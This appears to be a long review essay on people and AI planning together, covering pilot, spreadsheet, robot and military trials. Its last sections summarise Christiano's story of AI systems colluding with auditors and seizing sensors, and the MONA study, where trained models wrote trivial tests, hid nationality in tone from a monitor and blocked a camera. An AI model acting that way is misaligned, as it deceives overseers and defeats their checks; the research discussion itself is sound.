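The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't foreseen that this would affect the choice of route in case 1. They remark that they, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty. They conclude that designers need to work out what people will look at and decide in particular situations and then test the design, because a general rule such as "keep the person involved" isn't enough.

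### The price of doing it by hand

Case 2 shows the disadvantage of leaving the search to the pilot. The storm to the south looked smaller, but southern routes had a headwind and northern routes had a tailwind. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose a southern one. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map.

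The program included wind in its calculations every time. It was also better at choosing where to leave the original route. In case 1, two of the pilots who sketched turned off later than they should have, which wasted fuel. In the worst example, from case 3, a pilot drew a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the more sensible western route.

The program was good at searching through many routes, and sketching made pilots more likely to question the forecast. Case 3 shows how difficult it is to get both benefits from one tool.

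### Considering alternatives and still choosing badly

In case 3, storms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program automatically suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. The program could not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain.

Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion accepted it, even though nine of the ten had worked out both eastern and western routes in detail. Five of the pilots who could only sketch, and three of those with suggestions on request, had done the same. The group that explored the most also chose the poor route most often.

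Several pilots in the automatic group chose the program's eastern route in the same way. They looked at it and then made a western route of their own, but rejected that one because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the program's route without asking what would happen if the storms beside it grew.

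A pilot who could request suggestions found the same turbulence on a western route, raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, and chose that route. In causal-link terms, a threat to one link is a reason to look for another way to protect it before discarding the plan.

Sketching didn't prevent the mistake entirely. One pilot who had no suggestion drew the eastern route, choosing at each point the next leg that looked furthest from bad weather. Each choice made sense on its own, but the pilot never compared the whole route with a western one. When asked to compare the two in interviews afterwards, this pilot and one of those who had accepted the automatic suggestion both said the western route was clearly better.

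Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should offer the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also leave out routes that pass close to a developing storm, or warn about them. They did not test these ideas, and they point out that pilots might fixate on the offered routes and miss a better one. The experiment also did not test a tool that waits until the pilot has sketched a route before making a suggestion.

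### How much weight the pilot study can bear

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. A difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 30% of the time even if the tools had no effect. The differences in cases 1 and 2 are statistically significant, so there is good evidence that the tools changed the pilots' choices. But the evidence that automatic suggestions led to more dangerous choices comes from what a few pilots chose in one case and what they said as they worked.

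The tools made no clear difference in case 4. Pilots had fewer plausible routes to choose from, and they reasonably disagreed about whether to save three minutes or stay farther from the storm.

Cases 2 and 3 together give a rough idea of the balance. The pilots who could only sketch avoided the poor route (the slow one in case 2, the risky one in case 3) on 15 of 20 occasions, and each of the other two groups did so on 16 of 20. Always following the program's first choice, which was good in case 2 and poor in case 3, would have avoided the poor route on 10 of 20. By this count, all three ways of sharing the work were better than obeying the program, and none was clearly better than the others. But the two errors weren't equally serious, because losing eight minutes matters less than flying between two severe storms. Real flights also don't contain equal numbers of each kind of case.

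*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and monitor flights from the ground. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation and compare alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Including a second profession makes it less likely that the effect comes only from how pilots are trained.

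### Checking a spreadsheet agent as it works

Three experiments from 2026 tested ways of sharing the work with language models. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring comprehension. It presents Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can see the formula and the reason for it, ask questions, or change that step. If later steps depend on the change, the agent redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

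Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Afterwards, they explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted how often each explanation mentioned a step, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a particular cell. Explanations averaged 4.38 such mentions with Pista and 2.94 with the plain version, a statistically significant difference.

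The spreadsheets themselves were hardly any better. Participants met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without it. They also noticed slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 versus 1.75), but the tool had pointed out some of these.

This is some of the most direct evidence that taking part in a machine's work helps people explain what the machine did and why, which is close to causal reconstruction. However, the score only counted what people mentioned. Participants didn't have to use that knowledge, for example to fix the spreadsheet after a column moved, and someone who can describe every formula may still be unable to do that.

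Participants also trusted Pista more, and one therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues see this added trust as a benefit because it came from watching the agent work. But the results were barely more accurate, so at least some of the added trust may have been misplaced.

### Steering a team of agents

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that divide a task among several language-model agents. The paper's program, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a network in which each box is a subtask for one agent and each arrow shows that one subtask needs the result of another. The arrows resemble causal links, except that they carry data instead of conditions in the world.

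Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory revised plans that could contain errors and used them to answer questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. With a basic version of the program, they could edit the plan's boxes and arrows by hand or ask the planner to rewrite the whole plan. The full version also let them ask for changes to a selected part and included tools for merging and splitting subtasks.

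The extra tools made editing by hand feel easier. Participants rated the mental effort 3.9 out of 7 with them, down from 4.4. But they reached the right answer less often, in about 33 of 52 tasks instead of 37. This difference is too small to show that the tools made participants less accurate, though there is no sign that they made them more accurate. Participants also made more changes with the extra tools, about 45 per task instead of 30.

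Fatigue was another problem in the sessions, which lasted from 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, people checked intermediate results carefully, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. At the same time, their trust in the automatic merging and splitting tools grew. An operator who approves plans all day might also start to check them less carefully, and a 20-minute experiment would be too short to show this.

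A separate test without people helps to explain why revising part of a plan is risky. He, Kim and colleagues took plans that worked, broke them, and gave a language model an instruction for putting each one right. For arithmetic problems, they then ran the repaired plans:

| What the model could see and change | Correct answers overall | Correct answers when a step was missing |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the whole plan and could rewrite all of it | 84% | 86% |
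| It saw the whole plan but could rewrite only the selected part | 66% | 38% |
| It saw and could rewrite only the selected part | 55% | 13% |

Changing only the selected part protected the rest of the plan from accidental changes, as users wanted. But a new step often needs new links to the steps around it, and the model couldn't make them. The manager and the courier had the same problem when each repaired the vaccine plan separately. A tool that lets people redirect one part of a plan therefore also needs to check the links between that part and the rest. AMBIPOM used GPT-4o as its planner, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

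### Editing a robot's plan

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested plan editing with 35 people and a two-armed robot in *SHRIMP*. Participants typed instructions for a simple kitchen job, such as putting two cups and a bowl into a box, and a language model turned the instructions into a sequence of movements. Participants could watch the plan in a simulation before running it on the robot.

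Everyone used three versions of the program. One hid the plan, so people could change it only by rewriting their instructions. Another showed the main steps but did not let people edit them. The full version let them open each step, play it separately, reorder the steps and change details such as where the robot should put a cup.

Participants felt more in control with the full version than when the plan was hidden (3.50 vs. 3.15), and found the robot easier to understand (4.77 vs. 4.34). Showing the main steps without editing did not significantly improve either rating. One participant said that typing a value for an object's position was much easier than describing the place in words.

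None of this made a significant difference to how much of the job the robot completed. The full version also had a higher workload than the one that only displayed the plan, at 38 versus 30 on a standard scale. When Schroder and colleagues looked at the jobs separately, the increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest job. People who could already get what they wanted with a single instruction had little use for the extra controls.

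The studies of spreadsheets, agent teams and robots all found some benefit to the people involved, but none found a clear improvement in results. Each had only 13 to 35 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest one. At least one benefit, the richer explanations in the spreadsheet study, went beyond how people felt. Larger studies may not find an improvement in results either, since people who could edit a language model's everyday plans made the sound ones worse on average. As in the earlier experiments on judging plans, nobody had to carry on without the machine after something went wrong.

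### Teammates with rules that people can read

Machines can also work beside people, choosing their own actions moment by moment. The person then needs to predict what the machine will do, and one way to help is to give the machine rules simple enough for the person to read.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tried this in the building game Minecraft. A person and a software agent had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The agent gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. The agent chose its actions with a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. The tree changed as the house progressed, but never had more than four endings.

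First, 48 people watched recordings of the game with no explanation, with a short message about what the agent was doing, or with the whole tree displayed. The researchers stopped the recording every two minutes to ask questions. Explanations helped people understand how the agent made decisions, but made no difference to how well they knew what was happening, since they could already see the agent's screen.

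In a second experiment, people played the game themselves, and explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse. More detailed explanations also overloaded novices with information. The same tree that helped people watching could therefore hinder people building. Experts may already have been able to tell what the agent was doing, so reading about it only slowed them down.

Reading an agent's rules doesn't help much if the rules are bad and nobody can change them. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, therefore let people edit the agent's decision tree. They used the cooking game Overcooked, and first showed that existing agents cooperate badly. In one kitchen, the natural strategy is to pass ingredients across a counter. When the person put an ingredient on the counter, a publicly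 available agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the person adapted to the agent and each of them fetched their own ingredients, the team scored 40.

In another kitchen, the researchers programmed two pairs of agents with fixed strategies. The pair that shared ingredients scored 408, compared with 306 for the pair that worked separately. Agents trained by a leading method did about as well as the pair that worked separately, and people who played with them couldn't do much better. The researchers suspect that training with many partners, some of which acted at random, taught the agents not to depend on a partner.

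The researchers then trained an agent that chose its actions using a decision tree. After training, a program removed branches that could never apply or that repeated an earlier question. Between games, people could view the tree on a screen and change it. Each branch of the trained tree ended in a set of probabilities over several actions, so even someone who had memorised the tree could not always say what the agent would do next. The researchers had tried trees with a single action at the end of each branch, but these didn't learn to play as well.

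In a study of fifty people, those who could edit a readable agent improved significantly over repeated games and did better than those who could only read its rules. But agents based on ordinary neural networks, which people couldn't read, were easier to train and led to higher scores. Every version did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for cooperating.

This is encouraging for team design, because being able to redirect the agent helped in a way that reading its rules did not. But a team with a readable, editable partner still did worse than a team with a more capable partner that nobody could read. The hand-written strategy suggests this was partly because training hadn't taught any of the agents to cooperate, which reading their rules can't fix.

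### Reviewing the work afterwards

The Minecraft players had to read about their partner while building, whereas the Overcooked players could study the tree between games, when reading didn't distract them from cooking. Armies have long used the same idea in the *after-action review*, a meeting in which a unit compares what it meant to do with what happened, asks why the two differed, and decides what to change.

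In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the after-action review for people assessing an AI agent. Participants who followed the procedure found significantly more of the agent's faults than those who didn't, and were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. It is unclear how much a review would improve the next joint task, because participants were looking for faults rather than working with the agent.

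A review can help only with later plans. If the first power cut spoils a batch of vaccine, a review can't save that batch, but the staff may discover that nobody could start the generator, and somebody could then correct the program's assumption that they can. To help, the review has to lead to changes in the machine as well as in the people. The Overcooked players could change their partner's rules directly. With a language-model agent, someone might have to change its standing instructions, and could check on the next run whether it followed them.

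### The cost of people's time

Involving people in planning takes time, sometimes a lot for a small job. Participants in the study of agent teams averaged about eight minutes per question. The robot's users had up to ten minutes to plan a job that most of them could have done by hand in well under a minute.

The earlier estimate for the clinic was that not understanding the plan loses an extra six deliveries in a thousand. If planning together takes the manager 15 minutes each time and prevents all six losses, that is 250 hours for a thousand deliveries, or about 42 hours for each delivery saved. That much time may be worth spending for a rare medicine but probably not for a routine batch.

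The clinic could save most of that time by using joint planning selectively. The program might involve the manager only when a plan depends on something it can't check, such as a neighbour's generator, or when conditions are unusual. Or the staff could plan a few deliveries with the program for practice and let it handle the rest. Neither option would do much good if people forget what they learned by the time they need it, and the experiments were too short to test whether they do.

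Selective involvement also requires the program to detect when human input is needed. In case 3 of the pilot study, the program had no information about the uncertainty of its forecast, so it could not have prompted the pilot to look more closely. A designer would have to build in a rule, such as always prompting the pilot when a route passes within a certain distance of a storm.

### When the team does worse than its better member

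A more basic objection is that people may make a good machine worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as numbers of standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing experiments that use different scores.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (0.23, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. Adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was the better performer. Combinations typically did worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved making a decision. In content creation tasks they did better by 0.19, but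 this gain was not clearly different from zero.

Simple arithmetic shows why a better machine makes the person's job harder. Suppose that a share *q* of the machine's plans are sound. The person spoils a share *f* of the sound plans and repairs a share *r* of the flawed ones. The team beats the machine alone only if

(1 − *q*) × *r* > *q* × *f*

If 90% of an AI's plans are sound and a person revising them spoils one in twenty of the sound ones, that person must repair 45% of the flawed plans to break even. If 99% are sound, the same person would do more harm than good even if they repaired every flawed plan. To be of any use, they would have to spoil less than about 1% of the sound ones.

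This is a serious problem for designs in which a person reviews and edits everything, but less so for a division of labour. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI worked on the same decision, with the AI giving advice and the person making the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance, and the average effect in these was slightly positive but too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The meta-analysis is good evidence against asking people to review and correct a stronger machine, but it hardly tests the kind of team that Johnson and Bradshaw have in mind.

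The wildfire game avoided this loss by having an AI agent narrow down the options that players chose from. This limited how badly a player could spoil a good decision, which means a smaller *f* in the formula. The opposite arrangement would let people propose the plan and have a program check every link, a kind of search that people find tedious.

The comparison with the machine alone also assumes that the machine could do the whole job. The route planner in the pilot study could have flown its own routes only if somebody had trusted it to, and it would have sent every flight in case 3 between the two storms. The clinic's program couldn't work alone, because somebody has to connect the generator. Average performance measured while the machine is working also leaves out outages. A manager who makes ordinary plans slightly worse but can save the delivery when the program is offline might still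 be worth having. An experiment would have to switch the machine off halfway through to measure that benefit.

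## Can a plan be trusted without being understood?

If human review tends to make a strong planning system's plans worse, one response is to stop asking people to understand them. People could trust the plans for other reasons, such as the system's past results or its agreement with other systems.

Armed forces already face this choice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, through a platform from the software company Palantir. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. The system scans intelligence and operational systems and, within seconds, gives commanders options based on what it finds, though people still select the targets.

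### The Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas to find out how much AI tools could help battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the first trial, crews ran a combat scenario without the tools and then similar scenarios with them, according to an official release on the website MilitarySpot. Crews had already practiced by the time they used the tools, which could explain part of any improvement.

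For the July trial, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon system for each target. According to the official results in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people.

A general involved in the programme was more cautious with reporters. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the kind of sensor the weather required. The general concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

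That may be hard at this speed. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, although a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid solutions, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours per problem.

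In practice, battle managers chose from a ranked list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. It doesn't report whether the reasons helped anyone notice a wrong sensor.

The September trial covered whole courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the figures that officers and commentators have quoted most often since:

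| | Best AI tool | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share rated viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

The human operators were not at their best. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the organisers deliberately put them under pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training, including some in space and at sea. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. Unlike the best tools, the operators often forgot or misremembered details. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

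The software also had human help, since the company with the 97% score had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its program could use. Richards and Arrington add that the trial was only a two-week sprint, and the colonel said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that forces can carry out. If software got each step right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors.

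The 97% also does not show that the tools had stopped making mistakes about the weather, because the simulation did not fully include weather. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

None of the published accounts describes a test of comprehension. Air Force researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the July trial, and Henley's account of the September trial describes growing trust. The 2026 reports don't describe a comprehension test either. In May, the Air Force connected three AI tools: one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third produced courses of action. A captain said the crew could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. In *DAF accelerates joint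 C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, Henley mentions measures of how crews carried out the process, but none of whether they could explain a step's purpose or repair a plan.

One lieutenant in the September trial called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Someone has to supply the other 20%, which probably requires understanding the rest of the plan.

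### The case for trusting what nobody can explain

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, think the more serious problem will come when the plans are too good. They argue that advanced AI will find strategies that people would not, and that the more creative a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to see why it should work.

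Their example of such a strategy is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant.

Hill and Blair don't expect explanations to solve the problem. The reasons an AI system gives for a plan may not reflect how it produced the plan, and a commander in battle has no time to investigate. Hill and Blair cite a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed their decisions by probing the logic of AI recommendations. Commanders would therefore have to act on plans they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts without understanding its own.

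They illustrate this with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant planned to take the city of Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory and abandoning his supply lines. His subordinate William Sherman thought this would put the army in exactly the trap the enemy wanted. Sherman followed orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

Hill and Blair propose two checks before a machine's plan reaches a commander:

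- *Consensus*: several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, and a plan goes forward only if their answers agree. Artillery units similarly fire only when separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance.
- *Disagreement*: if the systems differ, a person investigates. Hill and Blair compare this to gunners who expect their first shots to miss and use the size of the miss to correct their aim.

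Comparing answers is fast, works without access to a model's internals and doesn't depend on whether the model's explanations are faithful. It would probably catch many errors that only one system makes, such as a misread date. But Hill and Blair present no experiment, and the artillery comparison leaves out several difficulties.

### What agreement can establish

Two separate calculations protect gunners against arithmetic errors. But if both start from the wrong target location, they will agree and the shells will land in the wrong place.

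A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a share *c* of cases, something misleads all the systems at once. In the rest, each system errs independently with probability *e*. The chance that all *n* systems are wrong is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*ⁿ

With *c* at 2% and *e* at 10%, a single system is wrong about 12% of the time. Two systems are both wrong about 3% of the time, and three are all wrong about 2.1% of the time. A hundred systems would still all be wrong 2% of the time, because adding systems doesn't make the shared cause less likely.

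These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *c* for military planning systems, but it may not be small. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which armed forces rely on similar AI systems and lose the variety of thinking that helps people recognise surprise and deception. Independently built systems can also receive the same inputs, as the tools in the Air Force's September trial did. If none of the planning programs at the clinic's depot has the notice about the power cut, they may all agree on the two-step plan that spoils the vaccine. In war, an enemy who learns what misleads one system also has good reason to try it on the others.

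Plans also differ from firing data because a problem can have more than one good plan. One program might send the generator van, while another might take the vaccine to a clinic with backup power. A person who compared the two plans would then look for an error that isn't there. A gunner can see where a shell landed, but comparing two plans doesn't show which one is wrong.

People would also have to step in quite often during these checks. In the model, three systems give a mixture of right and wrong answers in about 26% of cases. A commander who had stopped trying to understand the plans would still have to judge about a quarter of them, presumably including many of the hardest.

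More fundamentally, requiring systems to agree on a plan conflicts with the reason for having the checks. Hill and Blair want commanders to benefit from strategies like Move 37, but unusual plans are the ones other systems are least likely to come up with on their own. Requiring agreement would tend to filter out these plans and leave the obvious ones, which people are more likely to understand anyway. This would be less of a problem if the other systems checked the unusual plan instead of each making their own, but they might share the assumptions they were checking.

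An operator can have good reason to agree with a plan without knowing what each step is for. That agreement won't help them avoid making the wrong change to the plan if the van breaks down.

### What Sherman had to go on

Hill and Blair say that Sherman "knew and trusted his superior". This weakens the comparison with AI, because a commander has no such relationship with a program that may have changed since last month's update.

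Sherman's difficulty was also different from the one Hill and Blair expect AI to cause. He knew what Grant intended to do and could say what might go wrong, but he doubted that it was worth the risk. An experienced general in that position can still carry out his part sensibly when conditions change, whereas a commander who doesn't know what a march is for may not be able to.

The example also benefits from hindsight, since people remember Vicksburg because the plan worked. A plan that looked reckless and failed would be a poor argument for trust. To know how far to trust baffling plans, we would need to know how often they fail.

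People nevertheless often trust another person's unexplained judgement. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described intuition as fast problem-solving in which experts cannot explain in detail how they reached the answer (cited in War Room, 2025, an online publication of the Army War College). It would be unfair to reject a machine's plan for lacking an explanation that an experienced commander couldn't give either. In both cases, trust would have to rest on a record of results.

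A useful record takes a long time to build. It takes roughly 300 successes in a row, on plans similar to the next one, to be reasonably confident that a planner's failure rate is below 1%. A planner that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 plans without a failure. A clinic with daily deliveries could collect that many results in a year, but no general will ever have 300 campaigns like Vicksburg to learn from. Simulation can supply enough campaigns, but only helps if it includes whatever will make the real plan fail. The Air Force's simulation did not fully include the weather.

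### Who should remain on the staff

Richards and Arrington would keep more people involved. They note that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information a decision needs. Each section of a headquarters therefore maintains a "running estimate", a continually updated judgement of its own area, such as supplies or the enemy's position. AI can now do much of the searching and summarising behind these estimates.

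Their October 2026 proposal would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave mostly intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. A smaller headquarters can split up more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect. They want the Pentagon to test the idea in one headquarters before extending it.

Unlike agreement between machines, this leaves someone who can be asked why the fuel is going to one place and not another, and who has to stand by the answer. Richards and Arrington also recognise the main danger. Spare people help keep a headquarters working when an enemy cuts its network or it loses a section chief during a crisis. The machine may also be out of reach then, so whoever is left must continue the plan alone.

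The proposal assumes that officers can coordinate and answer for information without having learned to produce it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat give reasons to doubt this. They draw on the nineteenth-century Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote of a commander's *coup d'œil*, the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. In their view, officers develop this ability by repeatedly making their own judgements, and it weakens if they habitually defer to a machine. If junior officers no longer prepare estimates, a headquarters might work well for ten years and then run out of people qualified to lead its sections.

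This concern is plausible but rests mostly on theory. It fits the experiment in which pilots who sketched their own routes paid more attention to the uncertain forecast, but that experiment compared tools on a single occasion and did not follow anyone's judgement over years.

Trained people may be somewhat better at judging when to rely on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 comparison of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public, found some evidence that the cadets' reliance on AI was better calibrated. However, the study concerned identifying targets rather than judging plans, and the cadets had not spent a career working with such systems.

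Several proposals aim to preserve the skill. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends planning exercises in simulation, after which officers must reflect on how they used the AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to record their reasoning, assign people to challenge it and keep a way of working without computers. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the Army War College's press, argues that armies should judge how well the whole system of people and machines suits its surroundings, not just how well the model performs.

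The trial headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose could test this directly. The organisers could disconnect the AI halfway through an exercise and compare how well the smaller staff continued the plan with how well a staff of the usual size did. Repeating the test after a year or two would show whether the officers' skills had declined.

### Plans that people cannot check

The military proposals assume that a person with enough time and training could usually tell whether a plan was sound. AI safety researchers often argue that this assumption fails for plans made by systems far more capable than people.

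An AI system that plans much better than people considers options they would not think of, and its plans have to work in a world they only partly understand. If someone could trace all of a plan's effects in advance, the system would not be much better at planning than that person. People therefore cannot check the system's most useful plans by reading them.

In a common illustration, someone in the thirteenth century is shown the design of an air conditioner. They could see where every pipe went and still not know why cold air would come out, because the machine depends on facts about pressure and heat that nobody had discovered. In the terms used for the vaccine plan, they could examine every step but couldn't tell that one step brings about the condition the next one needs.

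The example also suggests two replies. First, a plan that can't be checked in advance may still be safe to try on a small scale. Someone in the thirteenth century could build the machine, turn it on and feel the air. Second, it may be possible to explain the plan to someone willing to study it. The same person could learn the missing physics, much as the clinic's manager could learn about the power cut, though that would take longer.

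Both replies have limits. Trying a plan out doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible, and teaching takes time that a commander may not have. Neither is reliable if the system is trying to mislead the people who check it. The argument is strongest where all these problems occur together. It is weaker against the tools in the Air Force trials, because the 97% figure is meaningful only if the Air Force could tell which plans were valid.

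### Judging by results alone

People can judge a plan by how it turns out instead of reading it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explores where that could lead. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people gradually lose track of what the systems are doing and why. They end up judging the systems by results such as profits, popular products and cities that stay safe in war games.

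Problems appear early. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city after finding that they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything seem fine. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People correct each problem by adding satellites, more cameras and auditors for the auditors, and by penalising any result that later turns out to be false. These corrections work for a long time, but the sensors eventually become too complicated for people to understand. Finally the machines take control of the sensors, and nothing in the reports shows that anything is wrong.

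In Christiano's story, which he did not offer as a forecast, AI is harder to align, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. But the weakness it describes also exists on a small scale. The clinic cannot directly observe whether its vaccine is still good, so it might rely on a thermometer in the refrigerator. A planner that developers reward for the right reading could get one by keeping the vaccine cold or by having someone move the thermometer to the cool box. If people check only the reading, both plans will always appear to work.

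Collusion like the auditors' could also weaken Hill and Blair's proposal. The proposal treats each system as an independent source of evidence, but capable systems might learn to agree with each other because agreement gets their plans approved.

### Rewarding only steps that people can foresee to be good

If people can't check every plan a machine might find, developers could train it to find only plans that people would expect to work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

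The method changes *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a high score, called the reward. In the ordinary version, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards later

The later rewards are what allow the program to discover long plans, including ones that nobody foresaw. They also encourage it to cheat in stages, by taking a harmless-looking step now that makes a higher score possible afterwards. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

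reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The program can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer. If the overseer has no reason of their own to approve a step that sets up a later trick, the program gains nothing from taking it, even when the overseer doesn't recognise the trick.

In the vaccine plan, the program would get credit for sending the generator van if the overseer could see why it would be useful. An overseer who hadn't heard about the power cut probably wouldn't approve. The method lets the program explain a step first, so it could mention the electricity company's notice. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this also gives the program more chance to win approval with a misleading explanation.

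They tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same rewards for each step.

In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

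In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model checked for any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its tone. Given two applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Welsh or English, it described the English applicant's finances more critically and then used that tone to reject the loan. A supervisor who read only the rewritten application would have seen a sensible summary. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's hardly changed.

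In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information. The result therefore does not show that the watching model caused the concealment.

The remaining setting was a simple grid game where a program had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block in the hole. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so they could score with both. The MONA program pushed in one block, as intended. The researchers could also make the overseer's estimates less accurate in this game. Even when the estimates were quite inaccurate, the researchers could find a planning range long enough for the program to do well and short enough to prevent cheating.

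### What the method gives up

MONA fails if the overseer's approval depends on a step's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten loan application by how good a decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model under training soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite. To prevent this, overseers have to approve a step because it seems sensible to them, not because it has led to good results. People in Christiano's story do the opposite. This requirement also rules out the kind of track record that could justify trusting an unexplained plan.

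The main drawback is that the program will not learn good strategies that people can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, and they accept that loss, whereas Hill and Blair draw the opposite lesson from the same move. Go has a perfect measure of success, so a baffling move that wins must be good. When the measure is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and people can't be relied on to tell which.

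A program trained by this method with Sherman as the overseer would never have proposed Grant's march. Whether it is worth giving up such plans depends on how often they succeed and how bad the failures are. A failed plan in Go loses one game, but a general with an army behind enemy lines could lose the army, so it may be better for him to forgo an occasional victory like Vicksburg.

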